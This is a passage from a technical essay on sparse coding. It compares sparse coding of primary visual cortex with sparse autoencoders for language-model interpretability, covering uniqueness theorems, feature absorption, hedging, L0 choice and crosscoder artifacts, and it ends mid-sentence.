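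Neurons that rarely fire are the main problem in measuring sparseness. If firing rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 spike per second, and experimenters miss every neuron below that mean, they will record only 37 percent of the population and measure an average rate of 2 spikes per second. The neurons most relevant to a very sparse code are the most likely to be missed, so electrode recordings probably understate sparseness. The receptive fields used to judge learned filters have the same weakness, because they come from cells that were easy to record.

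Another version of the talk, *What the other 85% of V1 is doing*, gives the calculation behind the title. If researchers have studied 40 percent of the cells, and their models explain 30 to 40 percent of the variance in those cells' responses, then they have accounted for 12 to 16 percent of what V1 does. This estimate is rough because it multiplies a share of cells by a share of variance and counts everything else as not understood, including neurons that might turn out to be ordinary.

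Choosing stimuli is difficult for the more basic reason that an image patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 levels of grey can take more than $10^{100}$ forms, too many for any experiment to try. Bars and gratings are a tiny selection of these, and a neuron that responds to them may respond more strongly to an image nobody has shown it. Olshausen also pointed to evidence that less than 5 percent of the excitatory input to V1's main input layer comes from the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes. Much of the rest comes from other cortical neurons, whose influence a fixed filter leaves out.

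Imaging has made the samples much larger, but studies still select which neurons to analyze. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025) recorded 29,608 neurons in mouse V1 and kept the 14,504 that responded reliably to 500 test images. A neuron that responds to one natural image in a thousand has about a 61 percent chance of responding to none of those 500, so filtering for reliability can remove the neurons that an extremely sparse code would contain.

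### Predicting responses to new images

Knowing a neuron's receptive field is useful only so far as it predicts the neuron's responses. To test these predictions, researchers fit a model to the neuron's responses to some images and measure how well it predicts the responses to others. A neuron's response varies even when the same image is repeated, so researchers usually score the model by the share of explainable variance it predicts. Explainable variance excludes the variation between repeats.

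Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, compared several models on 166 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. The macaques saw 1,450 photographs and textures made from them, each for 60 milliseconds.

| Model | Explainable variance predicted |
|---|---|
| One linear filter per neuron, followed by a fixed nonlinear function | 16.3% |
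| Network with one layer, fitted to the neurons | 34.5% |
| Bank of Gabor filters, including units for complex cells | 45.6% |
| Network with three layers, fitted to the neurons | 49.8% |
| Fifth layer of VGG-19, a network trained to classify photographs | 51.6% |

The first row, a single linear filter, matters most for the 1996 result because researchers compared such filters with sparse coding's elements. The filter predicts only about a sixth of what an image-based model could predict, so even a perfect match would leave most of these neurons' behaviour on natural images unexplained. Gabor functions do much better when a model combines many of them and includes the squared responses used to describe complex cells, which tolerate shifts in an edge's position. The deep networks outperform this filter bank by only about 4 to 6 percentage points, and their advantage was unrelated to how narrowly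 a neuron was tuned or whether it was simple or complex.

Models trained for different purposes can predict V1 responses about equally well, a problem similar to the one with matching shapes. VGG-19 learned to name objects, but the network fitted directly to the neurons, with no such task, did nearly as well, so VGG-19's score does not establish that V1 is optimized for recognizing objects. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images* even reports the opposite ranking, with a directly fitted network ahead of the best layer of VGG. The VGG model also had 25,601 adjustable readout weights for each neuron. Cadena and colleagues controlled these by favouring solutions with few nonzero weights, and without any such constraints the score fell from 52 to 33 percent. The experimenters chose this sparsity penalty for the readout, and it has no bearing on whether the neurons themselves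 use a sparse code.

In 2019, Cadena and colleagues wrote that sparse coding had been evaluated only by showing that its filters look like Gabor functions. They weren't aware of any version that could predict V1's responses to natural images, and suggested building one. *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* describes a test along these lines, comparing how well networks predicted macaque V1 responses when their first layer came from either a sparse coding dictionary or Gabor functions. The networks with the sparse coding dictionary predicted the responses much better, especially for neurons that earlier work had found to prefer complex patterns.

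That is stronger support for sparse coding than a resemblance between filters, because the dictionary had to predict responses that played no part in choosing it. But it supports the dictionary more than the penalty, because the sparse coding filters were more varied than the Gabor functions, and another method that learned equally varied filters might have done as well. To test the inner loop, researchers would need to compare two models that share a dictionary, one with competition between units and one without.

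### Making an image for one neuron

A model can predict responses to ordinary photographs well and still be wrong about what a neuron responds to most. Walker and colleagues (2019) used inception loops to test a model's predictions about this. They recorded thousands of neurons in mouse V1, trained a deep network to predict the responses, and used the network to synthesize images that should drive chosen neurons as strongly as possible. Then they showed each animal the images made for its own neurons. The images drove the neurons more strongly than control stimuli did. Many looked unlike Gabor functions and had more complicated patterns, such as corners and textures.

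The last step makes this a demanding test. A search for the image with the strongest predicted response will exploit any error in the model, so a bad model tends to produce images that get little response from the real neuron. Matching shapes doesn't test the model this way, because the experimenter never has to show the animal anything new.

These results don't contradict the recordings of Gabor-like fields. The neurons in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* also came from mouse V1, and their linear receptive fields looked like Gabor functions. A linear field is the single filter that best describes a neuron, while a synthesized image shows the peak of the neuron's whole response, including nonlinearities. The two would agree for a neuron that adds up its inputs linearly. Where they differ, the linear field is a poor guide to what the neuron responds to best, which is what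 the 1996 filters were supposed to match.

Work from 2026 extends these findings. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* reports that V1 neurons often respond more to particular natural images than to the oriented contours they supposedly prefer. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* used inception loops to find how an image can change without changing a neuron's response. Combining this method with a map of the connections between neurons, it found that, within the upper layers of mouse V1, neurons tolerated more changes than the neurons that sent them signals. Pictures of each neuron's receptive field couldn't have revealed this, because it depends on which neurons connect to which.

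*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* examined the images that activate a neuron most and least. In V4, a later visual area, both sets of images had coherent patterns for neurons that didn't respond sparsely. One kind of curve or texture might excite such a neuron while another consistently suppressed it, whereas a unit in a sparse code should stay near zero for most images. Some structured suppression is expected from any linear filter, because the pattern that gives its lowest output is the negative of the one that gives its highest. When the same study simulated a simple cell as a Gabor filter, the least activating images had the same orientation as the most activating ones but the opposite phase. Structured suppression therefore counts against a sparse code only when it goes beyond what a linear filter would produce.

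## When a sparse code can recover the true causes

Recordings can show whether neurons respond sparsely, but not whether a sparse coding algorithm has found the right elements. Mathematicians have proved that if data are sums of a few elements from some dictionary, then under certain conditions an algorithm given only the sums must return that dictionary. Nobody has shown that photographs or language-model activations meet those conditions, and there are good reasons to think they don't.

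### What the theorems guarantee

The simplest guarantee is for ICA, with as many sources as measurements. If the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian, the data determine the mixing matrix apart from the order and scale of its columns, a result that goes back to Pierre Comon's work in 1994. The sources don't have to be sparse. One Gaussian source is allowed because, after whitening, its direction must be perpendicular to all the others, which leaves only one possibility. With two Gaussian sources, the data determine the plane they span but not their directions within it, as in the earlier two-source example.

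ICA can't deal with superposition, where features outnumber dimensions. Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved a counterpart for overcomplete dictionaries in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* They assumed that every input is exactly $x = Dz$, where $D$ has $m$ columns and $z$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries. The dictionary must also satisfy the spark condition, which says that no input has two different sparse descriptions:

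$$Dz_1 = Dz_2 \;\Rightarrow\; z_1 = z_2 \quad \text{whenever } z_1 \text{ and } z_2 \text{ each have at most } k \text{ nonzero entries}$$

This holds if any $2k$ columns are linearly independent. Given enough varied inputs, any other dictionary $D'$ of the same size that reproduces them all with at most $k$ active elements must then be

$$D' = DPS$$

where $P$ reorders the columns and $S$ rescales them. The learning rule doesn't matter. Any algorithm that reconstructs the data exactly within these limits has found the true dictionary.

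An example with three elements in three-dimensional space, two active at a time, shows why. Inputs that use elements 1 and 2 lie in one plane, and inputs that use elements 1 and 3 lie in another. These planes meet in a line, which is the direction of element 1. If each plane contains enough inputs, any other dictionary that also uses two elements at a time must encode some of them with the same pair. That pair then spans the same plane, so the other dictionary has the same planes and therefore the same lines.

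Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended the result to noisy data. If the reconstruction error stays below a small limit $\varepsilon$, each recovered element lies within $C\varepsilon$ of a true one after rescaling, where $C$ depends on the dictionary and the codes. This limit is very small when two elements are nearly identical. Two unit-length elements that are 10 degrees apart can be replaced by their average with an error of only about 9 percent of their length, so noise larger than that can hide the difference between them.

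Garfinkle and Hillar also showed that the data can contain only some of the possible combinations of elements, as long as each element appears in the same number of them, $r$, and the combinations containing a given element have nothing else in common. If the dictionary is too large, with $m'$ elements instead of $m$, the theorem still guarantees recovery of at least $m-(r-1)(m'-m)$ of the true ones. With 100 true elements and $r = 3$, a dictionary of 110 must contain at least 80 of them, but with a dictionary of 150 the theorem no longer guarantees any. A dictionary with fewer than $m$ elements can't fit the data within the error limit.

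### Checking the conditions

Independence fails for photographs because a high-contrast patch activates many filters at once. It also fails for text because a passage in French activates many related features together.

Strict sparsity is doubtful too. Objects in photographs hide one another instead of summing, and the 1996 penalty left many weights small but not zero. For language models, nobody knows how many features are active on a given word. If activations were sums of a few elements from a dictionary of a fixed size, reconstruction error should level off once an SAE reached that size. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. The squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 and was still falling at the largest size. Shrinkage from the L1 penalty probably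 accounts for some of the remaining error, but the results give no sign of a natural dictionary size.

The theorems also require impractical amounts of data. Hillar and Sommer's bound for randomly drawn codes is $k+1$ inputs for each possible combination of $k$ elements. For a dictionary of 192 elements with 10 active, that is about $1.6\times10^{17}$ patches, whereas Olshausen and Field trained on 400,000. But the bounds are sufficient, not necessary, and both pairs of authors describe simulations in which far fewer samples were enough.

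Garfinkle and Hillar note that testing whether a dictionary meets the spark condition is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in general. Almost every dictionary drawn at random meets it, but learned dictionaries aren't random. Filters for neighbouring positions in an image overlap heavily, and large SAEs contain many latents with similar directions.

Finally, the algorithm must reach a solution that fits the data, and Hillar and Sommer left open when it will. SAEs have a further problem because their encoders compute each code in a single pass. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved that when two or more features can be active and features outnumber dimensions, such an encoder can't find the best sparse code for every input, even where a slower search could. Before the nonlinearity, the encoder's outputs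 lie on a flat surface with no more dimensions than the activations, and setting negative values to zero can't make that surface cover every possible combination of active features. The theorem concerns the weights given to features in each code, so an SAE might still learn good directions, but from faulty codes.

### Reconstruction without recovery

Leask and colleagues give an example with three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents can use one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. An SAE with nine latents can use one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Both reconstruct every image perfectly. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular, one latent pointing between them needs less total weight than two separate latents, as in the earlier example with three elements in a plane. The L1 penalty is therefore lower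 for the nine-latent SAE, even though none of its latents represents a colour or shape on its own.

Limiting the SAE to six latents doesn't solve the problem. If you add any vector to all three colour elements of the correct dictionary and subtract it from all three shape elements, two active latents still reconstruct every coloured shape exactly, but all six directions are now wrong. The uniqueness theorem doesn't rule this out because it applies only when the strengths vary. Blue squares would have to fill out a plane, but here they are all the same point. A language model's on-or-off variables could cause the same problem.

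A dictionary can also be right even when it looks wrong. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which researchers used a random matrix to compress image patches to half their dimensions, then ran sparse coding on the result. The learned elements looked like noise. But when the researchers correlated the codes with the original patches, the familiar Gabor functions appeared, so the algorithm had found the right causes.

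### The favourable case

Early evidence for SAEs came from artificial data. In 2022 Sharkey, Braun and Millidge at Conjecture built data from 512 known features in 256 dimensions and recovered nearly all of them, using dictionaries from one to eight times the true size. They reasoned that SAEs of different sizes should agree once they are large enough to include all the true features, because there is only one correct dictionary and many incorrect ones. On the artificial data, agreement peaked at the right size. On a small language model, SAEs of different sizes often learned quite different latents, and the researchers couldn't tell whether they had found any true features. One of them later suspected that those SAEs hadn't been trained for long enough, but also thought that SAE latents were probably too fine-grained to match the network's own variables.

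Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, offer a theoretical reason for optimism. They start from a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues about networks trained to classify. Suppose hidden variables $z$ generate the data through some complicated function, and a network with a linear final layer reaches the best possible classification loss. Under the theorem's assumptions, the network's representation is then a linear function of those variables:

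$$y = \Phi z$$

The second step is sparse coding. If at most $K$ of $N$ variables are active and the representation has more than roughly $K\log(N/K)$ dimensions, the variables can in principle be recovered, even when they outnumber the dimensions. The third step uses interpretability scores in place of the missing list of true variables, on the assumption that a true variable is easier to interpret than a mixture of variables.

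As an illustration, Klindt and colleagues added an image network's representation of an elephant to its representation of a pink ball. The sum was close to the representation of a picture containing both.

Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that the steps don't yet form a complete proof. The theorem in the first step assumes as many dimensions as variables, while the second step is useful mainly when there are fewer dimensions than variables. The first step also assumes dense variables on a sphere, and the second assumes sparse variables in ordinary space. Addition also loses information, since "blue triangle and red square" has the same sum as "blue square and red triangle". And the theorem covers only classifiers at a perfect optimum, which real language models don't reach. The argument gives a plausible reason why sparse coding might recover a network's variables, but it doesn't guarantee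 that any existing SAE has done so.

### What the best dictionary contains when the assumptions fail

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) works out what any dictionary must look like if it minimises squared error plus an L1 penalty with non-negative weights, without assuming anything about how the data arose. The main condition is roughly that, in each pair of latents, each one still varies over its full range while the other is off. Sparse independent features easily satisfy this, and so do mutually exclusive categories under fairly mild conditions.

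A sparse code fails to recover the true causes when they form a hierarchy. Every labrador is a dog, so the "labrador" feature is never active without "dog". Suppose a network represents a labrador as the sum of two perpendicular directions, "dog" and "labrador". As with the blue square, using a single latent that points between them gives a lower L1 penalty than using one for each. The best dictionary therefore has a latent for labradors and a "dog" latent that is inactive for them, which researchers call absorption. With more latents available, the "dog" latent may disappear and leave one latent for each breed, which is called splitting.

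The uniqueness theorem shows the same problem in another way. Every combination that contains "labrador" also contains "dog", so looking at what the combinations have in common can't separate the two. Adding any multiple of the "dog" direction to the "labrador" direction, and adjusting the weight on "dog" to compensate, still reconstructs everything with the same number of active elements. Splitting is therefore no evidence that a network lacks general concepts, because an SAE would split them even if the network had them.

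Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents. Violations appeared when the same SAE was run on activations from other layers, on French or German Wikipedia, or on computer code. This is good evidence that the theory describes real SAEs. It also means that the relations between latents exist partly because the training objective requires them.

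If the dictionary can grow without limit, one optimal solution gives every data point its own latent. Points that lie along the same ray from a central point can share a latent, so latents stop splitting once every ray has one. This explains why Dorrell's conference abstract for *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* says that splitting can end, while the full paper says that it continues indefinitely. On a simple cross-shaped dataset, an SAE with 30 latents used only four. Language-model activations probably don't fall on a small number of rays, so splitting would end in something closer to a list of the data than to a list of features.

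### A test with 16,384 known features

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations more realistic than Conjecture's. They placed 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Many features are correlated, and 10,880 belong to trees in which a child can be active only when its parent is. By the rough formula that Klindt and colleagues use, recovery should need a little over 200 dimensions, ignoring constant factors, so 768 should be more than enough.

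Several kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents were trained on 200 million samples, and each latent was scored on how well it detected its closest true feature. The score, F1, combines the share of the latent's firings that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that the latent detects. A perfect score is 1. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so the data contained the information needed to detect those features.

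Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but did poorly at recovering the features. They choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what remains of the input. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better and recovered the features worse, apparently by exploiting accidental overlaps between directions. Matryoshka SAEs, which require small groups of latents to reconstruct the input by themselves, had the best recovery but rather poor overall reconstruction. O'Neill and colleagues suggested more powerful encoders as a remedy and found that they gave more interpretable latents on GPT-2. These results complicate that remedy, because a better search for codes helps only if the objective favors the right dictionary.

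Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the fault lies with SAEs, not with the hypothesis that features are directions, since they built their data to make that hypothesis true. That is fair, but the benchmark doesn't test the uniqueness theorems, because hierarchy and an undersized dictionary both violate the theorems' conditions. With 4,096 latents, an SAE could match at most a quarter of the features. They chose this size deliberately because they think SAEs for language models are always smaller than the true set of features. They also say that nobody knows how much correlation or hierarchy would be realistic, so a score of 0.88 can't be assumed to hold for a real model.

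### Different random starts and different sizes

If the data and the objective allowed only one answer, and training found it, two SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights would learn the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a pair as shared if both methods produced it with a similarity of at least 0.7. Random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions almost never have a similarity that high.

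Only 30 percent of latents were shared for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42 percent for one with 32,768 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Larger dictionaries had a smaller share of latents in common, as did SAEs that allowed more active latents. Longer training increased the overlap, which suggests that some of the disagreement arises because training stops short of an optimum. Klindt and colleagues likewise suspect that the SAE's weak encoder is partly responsible.

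The 30 percent figure does not hold for all SAEs or language models, because agreement depends heavily on the SAE's design. The SAEs behind that figure used TopK, and SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more. Earlier studies of smaller L1 SAEs on GPT-2 found that more than 90 percent of latents were shared.

A latent can evidently make sense to a reader and still depend on the random start. One latent without a partner fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its written description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it fired. Its nearest counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Shared latents did score better on average.

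Changing the size of the dictionary also changes what its latents stand for. Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time, and checked whether the error fell, meaning the latent carried information the smaller SAE lacked, or rose, meaning it repeated something already there. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half the size, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding these latents usually reduced the error. Other latents were narrower versions of ones in the smaller SAE, and some resembled several of them at once, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

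Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and astronomy, and many of the parts resembled latents from smaller SAEs. They concluded that no single size gives a complete list of indivisible units. The evidence that small SAEs miss things is strong, but the evidence about divisibility is weaker, because the second SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions and a sparse dictionary will split almost anything into parts. The result shows that the Einstein latent can be divided, but not that the network builds it from those parts.

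### Partial samples of one larger set

A defender of SAEs can reply that these dictionaries don't conflict. Perhaps the network has far more features than any SAE has latents, and each training run finds a different portion of them. The interpretable latents with no match in other runs fit this idea, as do the new latents in larger SAEs.

Paulo and Belrose's data allow a rough check of the simple version of the reply, which assumes that every feature has the same chance of being found. They trained nine SAEs on Pythia 160M, with a 42 percent overlap between pairs. Under that assumption, only $0.58^8$, or about 1 percent, of the latents in one SAE would have no match in any of the other eight. In a typical SAE, about 35 percent had no match, so the simple version is wrong.

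Sampling from a finite set of features can reproduce both figures if some features are more likely to turn up than others. For example, 38 percent of an SAE's latents could turn up in every run, while each of the others has a 7 percent chance of turning up in any other run. The full set would then contain about 300,000 features, roughly nine times the size of each SAE. But if SAEs sample from a finite set, the share of unmatched latents should eventually fall to zero as runs are added. Paulo and Belrose found that it seemed to level off above zero, though nine runs are too few to be sure.

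The unmatched latents might also be arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose mention that some features may not be single directions. If a network represents the days of the week around a circle, an SAE could cover the circle with several latents, and rotating them all by the same angle might work equally well. Each run would then give a different, sensible-looking set, and pooling the runs would make the list longer without getting closer to the network's own variable. Pooling SAEs of different sizes has a similar problem, because the list would contain "blue", "square" and "blue square" without showing which of them the network uses.

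Better agreement between runs would still help, because a latent that appears with only one random start is a poor candidate for a feature unless other evidence supports it. But agreement rules out only the random start as the source of a latent. PCA gives the same components every time, and they still miss the edges in photographs. An SAE with enough latents could learn all nine coloured shapes on every run and never find "blue". SAEs that differ only in their starting weights also share their training text, architecture and penalty, and any of these could produce the same latents each time even if the network doesn't use those latents.

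## What the penalty contributes to a sparse autoencoder's output

The penalty is the easiest to study of all the things that two training runs on the same language model share. Researchers can change it while keeping the model and the text the same. They can also build artificial activations from known features and see which features an SAE gets wrong. These experiments have traced several errors to the training objective. Some disappear with a different penalty, but others arise whenever an SAE must describe correlated features with a limited number of latents.

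### Shrinkage

An L1 penalty lowers the weight of a single active latent by $\lambda/2$. If the correct weight is 1 and $\lambda = 0.2$, the SAE returns 0.9. A weight of 1 would reconstruct the input perfectly, but its penalty is 0.20. A weight of 0.9 adds 0.01 in error and lowers the penalty to 0.18, for a total loss of 0.19.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this shrinkage with a number $\gamma$, chosen so that dividing every reconstruction by $\gamma$ gives the best fit to the activations. $\gamma$ is 1 for an SAE without shrinkage and 0.9 in the example. It was below 1 for SAEs with an L1 penalty, and stronger penalties lowered it further.

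Their fix, the Gated SAE, splits the encoder into two parts. One determines which latents are active and the other determines how strongly, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first. This brought $\gamma$ to about 1, and in many places in the models they tested, a Gated SAE needed half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction.

Correcting the weights afterwards would repair an SAE if shrinkage were the only harm the L1 penalty did, and in a toy network this correction nearly works. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) kept the same latents active and refitted their weights. Refitting raised the weights of an L1 SAE by 22.5 percent, which closed 91 percent of its reconstruction gap. It changed the weights of a TopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, by only 0.05 percent.

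The same correction helps less on language models. When Gao and colleagues refitted the weights of ReLU SAEs, they rose on average, as expected from shrinkage, but this closed only part of the gap to TopK. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of a trained L1 SAE and learned new scales and offsets for its latents. This removed the shrinkage but recovered only a small part of the Gated SAE's advantage, so the L1 penalty had probably also made the directions worse.

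Better reconstruction didn't clearly make the latents easier to understand. In a blinded comparison of 342 latents, human raters found those from Gated SAEs slightly more interpretable on average, but the difference could have been due to chance.

### Absorption

Shrinkage makes a latent fire too weakly. Absorption, which came up earlier with the labradors and dogs, can stop it from firing at all. Take a general feature $p$, such as "starts with S", and a specific feature $c$, such as "the word 'short'". Their directions are perpendicular and of length one, and $c$ never occurs without $p$. An SAE can describe the input $p + c$ in two ways:

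| Code for $p + c$ | Error | L1 penalty (with $\lambda = 1$) | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent along $p$ and one along $c$, each with weight 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| One latent along $(p+c)/\sqrt2$, with weight $\sqrt2$ | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |

The merged latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty. The SAE still needs a latent along $p$ for other words that start with S, but this latent must stay off for "short", or the reconstruction would contain $p$ twice. This latent therefore seems to mean "starts with S" but has an exception for no reason a reader could guess.

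Training can also reach this solution gradually from the correct one. Let the specific latent point along $c + \delta p$, and let the general latent fire at only $1 - \delta$ when both features are present. The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, while the L1 penalty is

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove this for a version that doesn't fix the length of the dictionary elements, where the penalty falls from 2 to 1.

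They also showed this in a small experiment with four perpendicular features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When they changed one feature so that it occurred only when another did, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one and still recovered the two unrelated features. Nothing else had changed, so this dependence must have caused the error.

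Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy isn't strict. When the specific feature appeared without the general one 5 percent of the time, the general latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present. Varying the strength of the general feature also produced partial absorption, in which the general latent fired weakly on some inputs and not at all on others.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model, Google DeepMind's Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs that DeepMind had published for it. They chose the first letter of a word as the concept because the correct answers are easy to list. For comparison, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn from labelled examples to predict the letter from the model's activations. No SAE had latents that detected first letters as well as the probes did.

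In one of these SAEs, latent 6510 appears to represent "starts with S" and has an F1 score of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", although the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its direction is about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as latent 6510's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes roughly the same amount of "starts with S".

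Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues then set each latent to zero in turn and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. Once they had removed the probe's direction from it, setting it to zero had little effect. This is good evidence that the latent carried the letter information the model used, and that its label, "short", was incomplete.

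They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low because it includes only cases where the main latents for a letter don't activate at all and a single other latent takes over. They also chose the thresholds by looking at examples. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes a design for learning hierarchies of latents, still measures absorption with first letters, so it's still unclear how common absorption is for other kinds of concept.

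Limiting the number of active latents directly doesn't remove the incentive to merge. In the table above, merging reduces the L1 penalty by 29 percent but cuts the number of active latents in half. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs.

A latent can be silent for reasons other than absorption. In Bal's toy network, some pairs of unrelated features had opposite directions. A latent can't have a negative weight, so one that points along the first feature never fires for the second. The usual measure of similarity ignores the sign and counts the latent as a match for both. Even in a well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 matched features had a latent that never fired for them. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether opposite directions need separate latents. Allowing negative weights would make Bal's silent latents fire, but each would then combine two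 unrelated features.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs penalize absorption. If one of their small groups of latents includes a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", and the "starts with S" latent fails to fire on "short", no other latent in the group can correct the resulting error. But small groups also cause a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call hedging.

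Suppose $p$ occurs alone on 30 percent of inputs and together with $c$ on 10 percent, and the SAE has only one latent. If the latent points along $p$, it misses $c$ every time, and the average squared error is 0.10. If it points 17 degrees away from $p$ toward $c$, it reconstructs $p$ slightly worse and $p + c$ much better, and the average error falls to 0.07. When the latent's weight is the length of the input along its direction, the best angle $t$ satisfies

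$$\tan 2t = \frac{2\,P(p \text{ and } c)}{P(p \text{ alone})}$$

In one of the paper's toy experiments, these probabilities were 0.05 and 0.20. For those values, the formula gives a latent whose component along $c$ is 0.24 times its component along $p$. The ratio in the trained SAE was about a quarter.

The reconstruction error causes this mixing. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent it when $c$ occurs only with $p$, because the latent already fires on every input that contains $c$. It also doesn't help when the two features are negatively correlated, where the latent learns a negative component of the missing feature. A stronger penalty does help when the features are positively correlated but also occur separately, because a mixed latent would then fire more often.

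To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent contained part of a missing feature, it should lose that part once a new latent represents the feature. They compared the result with the same SAE trained equally long without the new latents, and subtracted the change expected along random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, hedging fell sharply as the number of latents rose from 128 to 65,536, but never reached zero. In a separate case, they added a single latent that turned out to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most to it responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link style sheets.

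BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs, mixed features together more than L1 SAEs did, so the L1 penalty may prevent some of this mixing.

Making a dictionary wider therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. Absorption subtracts some of the specific feature from a general latent's encoder and hedging adds some, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make the two errors cancel by adjusting how much the small groups in a Matryoshka SAE count in training. In a toy model with known features, the right setting gave almost perfect latents. On Gemma, an intermediate setting beat both the ordinary and the standard Matryoshka SAE on several benchmarks but not all. However, one setting can't always balance every feature, and in a real model nobody can check directly whether the errors have cancelled.

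### The wrong number of active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. Rehn and Sommer chose the strength of their penalty by comparing the filters with recorded cells. SAE researchers have no such recordings, and they usually treat L0, the number of active latents, as a free choice between accuracy and sparsity.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that the choice of L0 changes which features an SAE learns. They built artificial activations from 50 features with perpendicular directions and correlated activity, with 11 active on average, and trained SAEs with 50 latents. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered every feature. At 18, many latents were still correct, but at 5, every latent mixed several features.

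The incorrect dictionary had a squared error of 2.73 and the true dictionary had a squared error of 4.88 when both were limited to an L0 of 5. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and that comparison would have led them to reject the true dictionary.

When L0 is too low, the training objective itself favours the wrong dictionary, so better training doesn't solve the problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution for data with two active features on average, but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. They also prove that when L0 is too low, small changes to the correct dictionary can always reduce the error. Raising an initially low L0 later in training left many latents wrong, but an SAE that started with too high an L0 recovered once they lowered it.

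Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest using the similarity between latents to check whether an SAE trained on a real model has a suitable L0. Latents that mix the same features point in more similar directions, so the average similarity between pairs of latents should be lowest near the right L0, as it was in the toy data. In SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that could use only a few latents also worked best at an L0 of around 200. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

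The evidence against very low L0 values is fairly strong, but the figure of 200 is less certain. For one layer of Gemma, the similarity barely changed over a wide range of L0. The first-letter experiments suggest lower values, since the clearest letter latents came from SAEs with an L0 of roughly 25 to 100, depending on the layer. There may be no single right value, because some of Gemma's latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200 while others seemed more mixed. This suggests that different latents need different thresholds. JumpReLU can learn these thresholds, and in the toy data it settled near the correct L0 over a wide range of penalty strengths.

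### Latents that seem unique to one model

In one case, the penalty produced an apparent discovery about language models. Developers turn a base model, which continues text, into a chat model through further training, called fine-tuning. To find out what fine-tuning changes, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder, an SAE trained on the activations of both models for the same text. For a given input, each latent has one weight but two directions, one for reconstructing the base model's activations and one for the chat model's. If the base direction is close to zero in length, the latent seems to represent something that only the chat model has.

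Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found two ways in which the L1 penalty can create such latents when the concept exists in both models. For latent $j$ with weight $z_j$, the penalty is proportional to

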